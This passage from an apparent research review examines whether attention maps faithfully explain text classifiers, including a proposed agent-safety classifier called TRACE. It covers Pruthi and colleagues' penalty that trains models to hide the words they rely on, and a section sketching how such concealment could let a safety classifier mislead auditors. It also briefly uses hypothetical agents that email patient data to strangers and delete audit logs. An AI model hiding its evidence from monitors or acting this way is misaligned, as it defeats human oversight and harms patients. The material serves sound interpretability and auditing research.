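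Brunner and colleagues also proposed a fix called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the four-token example, this reduces both sets of weights to about 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.19. These no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights form a probability distribution again.

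In BERT, effective attention matched raw attention exactly for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, the size of the model's value vectors, and diverged from it as inputs grew longer. Raw attention to the separator token peaked in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared in effective attention, which fits the finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that the separator contributes little.

### Words and the positions above them

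In the last layer, an attention weight on the position of the word "email" applies to a vector that started as the embedding of "email" but now also contains much other information.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original word remains in BERT's hidden states by measuring how sensitive each state is to small changes in every input word. The word at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different word contributed the most at 30% of positions.

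Yet with a simple learned transformation, Brunner and colleagues could match 93% of the final hidden states to the right input word. These findings are compatible because the test only required picking the right word from the same short text, which averaged 58 tokens. A hidden state can keep enough of a word to identify it while consisting mostly of context. Someone who labels that position "email" is right about where it came from, but could be wrong about which information the readout took from it.

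The exact percentages may not carry over to newer models. BERT has no causal mask, and the work on sinks suggests that large models learn to limit how much they mix information between tokens.

Early highlights are also easier to interpret than late ones, because the causal mask lets each position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. In the Huntington's trajectory, the positions in the user's opening request can contain information about little beyond that request and any system instructions. Those in the final email call can also contain information about the patient search and the unresolved choice between several doctors. If a map highlighted that call, the readout might be responding to the act of sending an email, or to the whole sequence of events that made sending it a breach.

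### Tracing attention back through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace a position's contents back to the input words. The simpler is attention rollout, the method behind the driving maps in *Seeing Before Colliding*. In symbols, each layer contributes an equal mix of its head-averaged weights W and the identity matrix I, which stands for what each position keeps:

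A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives each input word's share in each final position.

Attention flow uses the same matrices as rollout but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input word's score is the largest flow that the pipes could carry between it and the final position. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, whereas in attention flow the smallest weight on a path limits how much it can carry.

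In a two-layer example, the sequence is a permission, a tool call and the readout, in that order. In the first layer, the tool call attends to the permission with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the readout attends to itself with weight 0.8 and to each of the others with weight 0.1. In the second layer, the readout attends to the tool call with weight 0.8 and to the permission and itself with weight 0.1 each.

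| Input | Raw weight in the last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Tool call | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Readout | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the raw attention map, the tool call is eight times as bright as the permission. Attention rollout scores them almost equally, because much of what the readout gets from the tool call originally came from the permission. Attention flow scores the permission slightly higher.

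Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage in a second test, which used a pretrained sentiment classifier and measured importance with gradients instead. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

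*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark independent of the model under study. Its proposed method also uses gradients and produces a separate map for each possible verdict, so researchers can use it to investigate which passages favoured "unsafe". Erel and colleagues later compared the methods on outlining objects in images. Rollout scored 55.4, better than raw attention at 46.4 but worse than the gradient-based method at 62.0. This comparison tests plausibility, though, and doesn't establish faithfulness.

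Rollout and flow correct for mixing between positions but ignore the length and direction of the value vectors, so they count a sink as a major source of information. This error is much larger in causal models, where the first token can attend only to itself and any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gave the first token 46.7% of its attention, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured, rollout through the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would assign more than 99.9% of the readout to a token that contributes almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models had no causal mask, warned about this bias towards early tokens and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can see, but that correction would not remove a learned sink.

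Flow is also impractical for long records, because the number of steps it takes grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. An ATBench-Pro trajectory would take roughly 10²² steps.

Erel and colleagues (2025) look for indirect influence within a single attention matrix. They treat the matrix as a Markov chain, a process that jumps from token to token with the attention weights as probabilities. One jump from the readout gives the ordinary map, and a second shows what the attended tokens attend to. TokenRank, which applies the idea behind Google's PageRank to tokens, is the long-run share of time the process spends on each token.

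TokenRank did identify influential tokens in image classifiers. When Erel and colleagues hid tokens in order of importance, accuracy fell faster with TokenRank's ordering than with simpler ones. For one family of models, the remaining accuracy averaged 0.64 of the original with TokenRank and 0.71 when they ranked tokens by the total attention received. For another family, the difference was much smaller, with averages of 0.26 and 0.27.

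TokenRank would be of limited use for TRACE. A layer applies its attention matrix only once, so the second jump doesn't correspond to any step in the model's computation, and TokenRank doesn't trace a final-layer position back to the words it absorbed. Under a causal mask, the chain also ends up at the first token and stays there. Erel and colleagues suggest a standard remedy for chains that get stuck: adding a small chance of jumping to a random token. But with a 15% chance of a random jump and 46.7% of attention going to the first token, that token would still get about 73% of the total.

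### The final layer of a long trajectory

Mixing is the most serious problem for a map like TRACE's, because Qwen3-8B's final layer comes after 35 rounds of it. Hong and colleagues interpret the highlighted words as the evidence that the readout retrieved. That interpretation is safest for the user's roleplay framing, if the framing comes early in the trajectory. The attack terms in the agent's step are more ambiguous, because their positions could also contain information from the framing and everything else that came before. If both are highlighted, the map might be showing two separate pieces of evidence or the same piece twice.

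Dilution is the next most important problem, and it gets worse as trajectories grow. In trajectories as long as ATBench-Pro's, hundreds of tokens with low weights can easily outweigh the few with high weights, so a final-layer map should show totals for whole steps as well as the highest-weighted words. The value correction matters at any length and is easy to apply. The sink may be weaker in the final layer, and Hong and colleagues could settle this by reporting the first token's share of attention. The null-space argument probably matters least here, despite its dramatic number, because the words' keys are fixed.

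## Experiments on attention in text classifiers, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, several research groups tested whether trained text classifiers could reach the same prediction with very different attention weights. Their results started a dispute over whether attention explains anything. Most of these classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word and updates a running state. The network was usually a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text once in each direction, so its hidden state at any word can contain information from the whole text. In ordinary classification, the attention layer weights each hidden state by comparing it with a learned vector that is the same for every text, then passes the weighted sum to an output layer. Each text therefore has one set of weights, and drawing the map doesn't require choosing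 a layer or a head.

### Importance scores and replacement weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They tested attention weights for both properties on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

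"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other scores of each word's importance. The gradient score is the sensitivity of the output to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on just over two-thirds of pairs, where chance would give half. The lowest values, 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes, came from a task that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey.

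These figures depended heavily on the encoder, the part of the network below the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that handles each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because attention ranks hidden states, in which the LSTM has mixed information from several words, while gradients and deletions rank the words themselves.

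A low τ doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace accept that neither of their importance scores is ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise. They argue that noise alone would not explain why the two scores agreed much better with each other than either did with attention. Later evidence weakens this test. According to a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with several established explanation methods, found only slight agreement between the methods, and concluded that consistency is a poor criterion for judging any of them.

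Jain and Wallace's experiments on replacement weights attracted more controversy. They held the hidden states fixed, shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even where one word had held a large weight. They then searched for the most different weights α̃ that left the prediction almost the same:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

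Here α is the original set of weights and ŷ is the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if no word has weight in both. Changing the weights on a two-word text from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a JSD of 0.37. The search often found weights whose JSD from the original was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original map highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", but the predicted probability that the review is positive stays at 0.01.

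The clearest exception was the task of recognising diabetes from a discharge summary. When the classifier predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search for alternative weights found only ones fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction no longer holds once attention moves away from them. The negative cases showed the usual pattern.

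Attention can matter even in long records if the evidence is concentrated, as in the diabetes summaries, which average 1,858 tokens. If agent-safety classifiers behave the same way, attention maps should be more reliable for sparse evidence than for compositional evidence, and more reliable for unsafe verdicts than for safe ones, which may not rest on any particular passage.

### Erasing the most-attended items

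In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights to sum to 1. Without this rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk, giving the output layer an input unlike any in training.

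The classifiers assigned topics to Yahoo Answers questions and ratings to IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes to choose from. Erasing the most-attended item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, but it seldom changed the predicted class. In models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the top sentence changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

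This doesn't prove that attention picked the wrong sentence. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the classifier can still be right after losing any one of them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem with redundant parts of a network, where removing one part has little effect but removing all of them has a large one.

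Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items cumulatively, in descending order of attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this in random order and in order of the decision's gradient with respect to each attention weight. The same redundancy affects every ordering, so if another ordering changes the decision after fewer erasures, the attention weights do not rank the most important items first.

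Erasing items in order of attention often changed the decision after fewer erasures than random order, but more than gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. Many decisions changed only after most of the items had been erased. By then, the average of the remaining items may be unlike the inputs the output layer was trained on, even with the weights rescaled, so the exact number of erasures is less informative than the comparison between orderings.

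The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed sooner with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and that nobody should treat it as the justification for a decision.

### An explanation or the only explanation

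Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the conclusions drawn from replacement weights.

One objection is that attention weights and the rest of the model depend on each other. A trained component computes the weights from the hidden states, and the other layers have learned to use its output. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would compute the new ones. They concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

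Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model makes a single prediction from them, so, as in the null-space argument, it is unsurprising that other weights give the same result. In their view, finding alternative weights doesn't make the model's actual weights false or meaningless.

Whether rival maps are a problem depends on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers accept any plausible account of a decision. By that standard, rival maps are no problem, and the right test is to ask people whether a map is plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that rival maps matter under this stricter definition, because if one model can produce very different maps for the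 same prediction, its map doesn't show how the input led to the output. They argue that Jain and Wallace had not demonstrated such a model.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention cannot provide causal explanations, because this would require changing attention while keeping all the other variables in the network constant, which is impossible. This requirement seems too strict. An experiment has to hold constant whatever comes before the change, but it is meant to measure the effects that follow. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, which is easy when only an output layer comes after the attention. In a transformer, changing attention in an early layer alters most of what follows. The total effect can still be measured, but it is harder to attribute to a particular path through the network.

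### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights:** train the same classifier with every word's weight fixed at the same value, and see whether it performs worse.
- **Random seeds:** train the classifier several times from different random starting points, and see how much its maps vary.
- **Frozen weights in a simpler network:** give the weights to a network that processes each word on its own, and see whether they help it.
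- **Adversarial training:** train a complete second model to make the same predictions with very different weights.

The table shows F1 scores for the four tasks on which they ran all the tests. The anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in discharge summaries, and SST consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
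| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simpler network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

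Equal attention weights lowered the LSTM's score by 0.069 on diabetes but only 0.009 on SST. The loss was also under 0.01 on two news tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their remaining tests because attention can't explain much in a model that scores almost as well with equal weights. One of these tasks was the baseball and hockey task, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. Those correlations are therefore weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

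Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models from different random seeds to measure how much attention maps normally vary between training runs. The maps stayed fairly similar for SST but varied widely for negative diabetes cases, which makes the distant alternative maps that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less remarkable. It also means that an auditor can get different explanations of the same safe-looking record from two equally good classifiers.

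The strongest result for attention came from using the LSTM's attention weights to guide the simpler network. On all four tasks, these weights helped the simpler network more than weights it learned itself, and on IMDB it matched the full LSTM. The LSTM's weights therefore identify words that help predict the label, but the test doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because it measures how useful they are to a different network.

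The adversary was the most direct answer to Jain and Wallace, because it is a single trained model that computes its own weights for every text. It learns by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b is the original model. In a binary task, TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities. KL measures how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. With λ at 0, the average JSD between the maps was only 0.04 to 0.10, so the maps stayed close when nothing pushed them apart.

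With a suitable λ, adversaries on all four tasks reached an average JSD above 0.4 and scored about as well as the original models. On IMDB, Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the JSD to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 fell only to 0.888. On Diabetes, however, F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, which is below the score with equal weights. These results confirm that very different maps can accompany nearly the same predictions, though the loss in F1 depends on the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that altering the attention weights for each text separately, as Jain and Wallace had done, greatly exaggerates how easy it is to find such maps.

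The simpler network usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights, and on SST and IMDB it did much worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that adversarial maps are worse than the originals. But the IMDB adversary itself still classified reviews accurately, with an F1 of 0.905, even though its map favoured words that, taken alone, were weak evidence of the label. Its LSTM had probably moved information from informative words into the hidden states at other positions. In that case, the map shows which positions the output layer used, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as showing which words the prediction depended on.

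### Training a classifier to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − s)

Here s is the share of attention on the words to be hidden. The penalty is 0.69λ when s is 0.5 and 0.01λ when s is 0.01, so the model can lower its loss by moving attention away from those words, provided it stays accurate.

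The experiments covered four classification tasks in which certain words were known to matter. In the first, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the hidden words were gender indicators such as "Ms." and "he". In the second, it had to identify a person's gender, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. The third was a sentiment task in which each film review was combined with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia and the whole review was hidden. In the fourth, the model had to predict university admissions from reference letters, with the applicant's rank and percentile hidden.

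The table gives results for BERT in per cent. Attention here is the average share that BERT's readout position, a special classification token, gave to the hidden words.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | under 0.001 |
| Gender | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
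| Sentiment | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | under 0.001 |
| Letters | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 75.2 | under 0.01 |

The gender and sentiment tasks provide the strongest evidence. Without the review, the sentiment model can only guess, so a model with 90.6% accuracy must be using the review, even though its attention map shows nothing there. Checking each head separately would not have helped an auditor either. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised the head that gave the hidden words the most attention, that head's attention to them also fell below 0.001% on these two tasks, and accuracy barely changed.

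Concealment reduced accuracy in some smaller models. An LSTM's accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 76.9% to 61.0% under the penalty. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to learn the task and hide the evidence at the same time.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a classifier can use information from the hidden words without the attention map showing it. An LSTM can carry the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set the attention on pronouns to zero in a trained LSTM, the model still got over 99% of the gender cases right. A simpler model, which couldn't mix words before the attention layer, gave the hidden words much longer vectors, which made up for their tiny attention weights. In BERT, they blocked attention between the hidden words and the others in every layer, so that only the classification token could attend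 to both. The concealment still worked, so it didn't depend on moving the information into other words first.

Three graduate students also viewed attention maps from three versions of the occupation LSTM, with 50 examples from each. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions but 0% of those from the model with the penalty, although that model was about equally accurate and still used gender. They rated how well the highlighting captured the real reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the model with the penalty. A version trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method also got 0% for gender influence, but the students rated its highlighting at only 1.00 because it often put all its attention on one uninformative word.

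The study had only three readers, although they agreed almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues also did not establish which individual predictions depended on gender, so the 66% does not measure correct detection. The study does show that the readers' judgements followed the highlighting, even when it concealed something the model used.

### Alternative maps and false maps

Finding different attention weights that give the same verdict doesn't show that the original map was wrong. Suppose an agent emails a patient list to a stranger and later deletes the audit log, and either action alone would lead a classifier to call the trajectory unsafe. The classifier's map highlights the email, but a search might find other weights that highlight the deletion and give the same verdict. The original map could still accurately describe what the readout used. It would be false if the verdict came from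 something else, such as an unusual file name that happened to be common in unsafe training examples.

Jain and Wallace showed that a different attention map could yield nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter strengthened this finding by training adversarial models that computed such alternative maps themselves. Serrano and Smith showed that attention often misranks hidden states by importance, although the state with the most attention usually affects the prediction more than a random one. Pruthi and colleagues produced maps that misrepresented which words the model relied on. They could tell the maps were false because the design of the tasks determined which words the model needed.

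However, those models' attention maps became misleading because of a penalty that ordinary training doesn't include, so the results don't suggest that a typical developer's map is misleading. They do mean that low attention on an input, such as a user's nationality, doesn't show that the classifier ignores that input.

### From one attention layer to many

Most of the early evidence came from recurrent networks. Bibal and colleagues list the architectures in 22 experimental contributions to the dispute, and only nine include a transformer. They also found few studies of models with several attention heads. Dangal and Shakya note that the research concentrated on classifiers, and they extend it to language models that generate text.

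The finding that changing attention does little harm is the least likely to carry over to classifiers of agent trajectories. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent models. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points in tasks with a single text, such as sentiment analysis, and by 27 to 69 points in tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question.

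They explain the difference by where the query comes from. When the input is a single text, the query is a fixed learned vector, so the attention layer acts as a gate that scales each hidden state by a general rule. When there are two texts, the second provides the query, so the weights depend on that text. TRACE classifies a single trajectory, but as a transformer it computes the readout's query from its input, and Bibal and colleagues note that the gate argument doesn't apply to self-attention. TRACE could therefore be much more sensitive to changes in attention than the early sentiment classifiers, as some newer models are. In *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), changing only the attention at the moment of answering altered the answers of vision-language models.

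Mixing is also a problem for TRACE, and probably a worse one, because TRACE has many more layers than the single LSTM that was enough to make attention on a position differ from reliance on the word there. For the equal-weights test, the relevant version for TRACE would equalise only the readout's weights in the final layer, since a transformer may be useless without any attention and still not need the particular row of weights in the map.

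Hong and colleagues could train TRACE eight times with different random seeds and check whether the same four kinds of passage stand out each time. This would take little compute, since training TRACE changes few parameters.

TRACE's design may also make concealment easy, because its map omits the latent tokens. A developer could add a penalty like that of Pruthi and colleagues to train the classifier to pass evidence through the latent tokens and place its remaining attention on harmless words. Nobody has reported trying this, and the frozen backbone might limit how well it would work. Still, the BERT results make it a realistic concern for an auditor who has only the map.

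Recent work on transformers gives a mixed picture of what raw attention can reveal. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. The model's attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 just before it used the word and 0.012 just before it avoided it. A map of those weights would look almost the same in both cases.

Attention can be much more informative when researchers learn how to interpret each head. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the finding that averaging across heads is unreliable. They treat each head's weights as a separate feature and use deletion experiments to learn how much each head should count. The resulting scores identified influential tokens about as well as methods that require many deletions for every new text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution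 Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, with 1,152 features for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer.

The meaning of such scores depends on what they are trained to match. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a small network to turn BERT's attention into scores that match words marked by people, which makes the highlighting more plausible to readers but not necessarily more faithful to the model. To get scores tied to TRACE's behaviour, researchers would have to delete passages from many trajectories, record how the unsafe probability changes, and fit the heads' weights to those changes.

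## Experiments that change where a model attends

In the text classifiers of 2019, changing one set of attention weights changed everything the output layer received. TRACE's Reader has many layers and heads, so information blocked in one head may pass through another. In models like this, researchers either block attention from one position to another or redirect it to positions they choose.

### Blocking and redirecting

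To block attention between two positions, a researcher replaces their score with minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. The attention weight becomes 0, and the other weights grow in proportion. In the earlier three-token example, "forward", "the" and "itinerary" had weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. With "forward" blocked, the other two weights rise to 0.269 and 0.731, and the head's output changes from (0.665, 0.850) to (0, 2.538). Only the change in the first entry comes from losing what "forward" contributed. The second entry roughly triples because the other two weights do.

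Blocking attention to a passage also scales up the contribution of every other token. The increase is negligible if the passage holds 2% of a head's attention. But if the first token is an attention sink that holds 90%, blocking it makes every other token's contribution ten times as large, and the verdict could change even though the sink held no evidence. A fair control therefore blocks other positions with about the same total weight.

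If the verdict changes much more than in the control, it depended on information passing directly between those positions in the blocked layers. If the verdict doesn't change, the model didn't need that route, but it may still have used the information, which could have come through another head, layer or position.

The simplest way to redirect attention is to add a bias δ to the scores of chosen positions before the softmax. If those positions together had weight w, their new weight is

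w′ = w e^δ / (1 − w + w e^δ)

Adding 1 to the attention score for "the", before the softmax, raises its weight from 0.090 to 0.212. A researcher can also replace the weights with a different distribution, such as one recorded in another run.

A changed answer shows that attention can affect the output, but not that the original weights produced the original answer. Any strong disturbance will change some answers, so the control should move the same amount of attention to arbitrary positions. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than it is in blocking experiments, because the chosen positions may hold nothing useful, their information may already have been available to the model, or the bias may have been too weak in the heads that affect the answer.

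### Blocking attention during factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced blocking, which they called attention knockout. They wanted to know how a language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they took about 1,200 such sentences that it completed correctly and stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words. They blocked every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. If they had blocked only one layer, the same information could have reached the last position in the next layer.

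Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The useful result is that the last position collects the relation ("is owned by") first and then the subject (the company).

The same experiment could check whether TRACE's published map shows the right layer. Suppose blocking the readout's attention to the risky passages barely changed the unsafe probability when done in the final layer, but sharply lowered it when done in layers 15 to 25. The evidence from those passages would then have reached the readout long before the layer shown in the map.

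Researchers would have to run this test on TRACE itself, because the details differ between model families. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers contribute most to adding facts about the subject at its last token position. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the output of whole components and found that early attention layers contribute more at that position in models based on Qwen, the family behind one of TRACE's backbones.

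### A bias towards function words

Dangal and Shakya used redirection to test whether function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation, act as relays that carry context forward through a sentence. If so, giving these words more attention should help a model use distant words. They added a bias of up to 2 to the score of every function word, in all layers and heads of four language models.

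| Model | Random seeds | Effect on use of distant words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better at short distances, slightly worse at long ones |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points |

OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost an average of 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the overall effect is about zero.

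The harm to Llama-3.2-3B is doubtful. The result rests on two seeds, and the largest loss came with a bias of 0.1, which can multiply an attention weight by at most 1.11. One would expect a stronger bias to do more damage.

The null results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because it isn't clear how much the bias changed attention. With the bias at 2, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya checked only that distance, and they acknowledge that sinks might have absorbed the bias at the longer distances where it had no benefit. Even at five tokens, the increase is surprisingly small, since a bias of 2 can multiply a small weight by up to 7.4. By the formula above, an increase of about 20% would mean that function words already had roughly 80% of the attention. The measurement may also have included other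 tokens, because OPT-1.3B's starting value, 0.0113, is the same as its average over all tokens at that distance.

The experiment gives reason for caution about attention averaged over a whole model. A bias applied to every head affects heads that need to attend elsewhere as well as any that relay context. It also favours words for their grammatical class, whether or not they are relevant. The result counts against the idea that more attention to function words generally helps, but we can infer little from it about the effect of moving one head's attention to a passage that holds evidence.

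Adding function words had a different effect. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at likely clause boundaries in GPT-2's input, the probability of a target word fell by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They suggest that a new comma adds a position with its own hidden state, where the model can gather context, while the bias only changes how much attention existing positions get. However, the content words also went into random places, so placement may explain some of the difference. If their explanation is right, TRACE's latent tokens, which are also new positions, could help in the same way.

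### Transplanting attention from one run to another

*Beyond Visual Memory* gives the clearest case of redirected attention changing a model's answers. It studies vision-language models that produce latent tokens before they answer. In several of these models, attention to the image is more concentrated at the latent tokens than at the answer tokens. If latent tokens help because of this concentration, imposing it on a run without them should restore some of the benefit.

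The experiment used questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and wrongly without them. The researchers removed the latent tokens and the markers around them, then changed the attention of the answer tokens in the layers where the difference in focus had been greatest. They kept the total attention on the image fixed and changed only how the model divided it among the parts of the image, in one of three ways:

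- **Transplant:** the distribution that the same model had used at its latent positions.
- **Sharp random:** a distribution just as concentrated, but on random parts of the image.
- **Oracle:** a distribution over the parts that show what the question asks about.

The table shows the percentage of these questions that each change recovered in three trained models. The last column compares transplant and sharp random on the same questions, with a 95% interval.

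| Model | Questions | Transplant | Sharp random | Oracle | Transplant minus sharp random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 | 5 (−6 to 16) |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 | 6 (−11 to 23) |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 | 3 (−5 to 11) |

The transplant recovered 36% to 47% of the questions, so attention at the moment of answering does affect the answer. But equally concentrated attention on random places recovered almost as many, and every interval for the difference includes zero. The experiment therefore found no reliable benefit from the particular places the model had attended to, though it had too few questions to rule one out.

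Zero is also too low a baseline for these percentages. Without latent tokens, the models had answered all these questions wrongly, so a disturbance could only leave an answer wrong or correct it. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Some of the 33% to 42% in the sharp random condition may therefore come from answers changing at random. A control with diffuse random attention would show how much of the recovery depends on attention being concentrated. Testing questions the model already answered correctly would show how many correct answers the same change makes wrong.

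The oracle results are further evidence that location matters. They are 16 to 23 points above sharp random in all three models, although the paired analysis doesn't cover this comparison. The models still got 40% to 51% of the questions wrong with attention on the right part of the image, so removing the latent tokens had done more than worsen their focus.

A version of this experiment would test Hong and colleagues' proposal that latent tokens shift TRACE's attention towards risky passages. Researchers would use a version of TRACE with a separate decision token. They would record how that token divides its attention among the words when latent tokens are present, then impose the same division on a run without latent tokens. Any verdicts this recovered would support the proposal only if focusing attention equally strongly on random passages recovered clearly fewer. The test should include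 trajectories that the model classifies correctly with or without latent tokens.

### Three measures of which sentence matters

Redirecting a model's attention tests whether attention can change its answer. Researchers can test whether attention picks out the parts of a long text that matter by comparing it with the effects of intervening on each part. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Thought Anchors* for the written reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, about the length of an ATBench trajectory.

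Bogdan and colleagues' first measure uses only attention weights. For every head, they averaged the weights between each pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, a few sentences received far more attention than the rest. Heads whose attention was highly concentrated in half of the problems tended to show the same pattern in the other half (a correlation of 0.67).

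For the second measure, attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

The third measure, resampling, doesn't involve attention. The model writes 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it. Continuations from before the sentence count only if they begin with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original. The original sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers. The same continuations also show how much the sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence appears.

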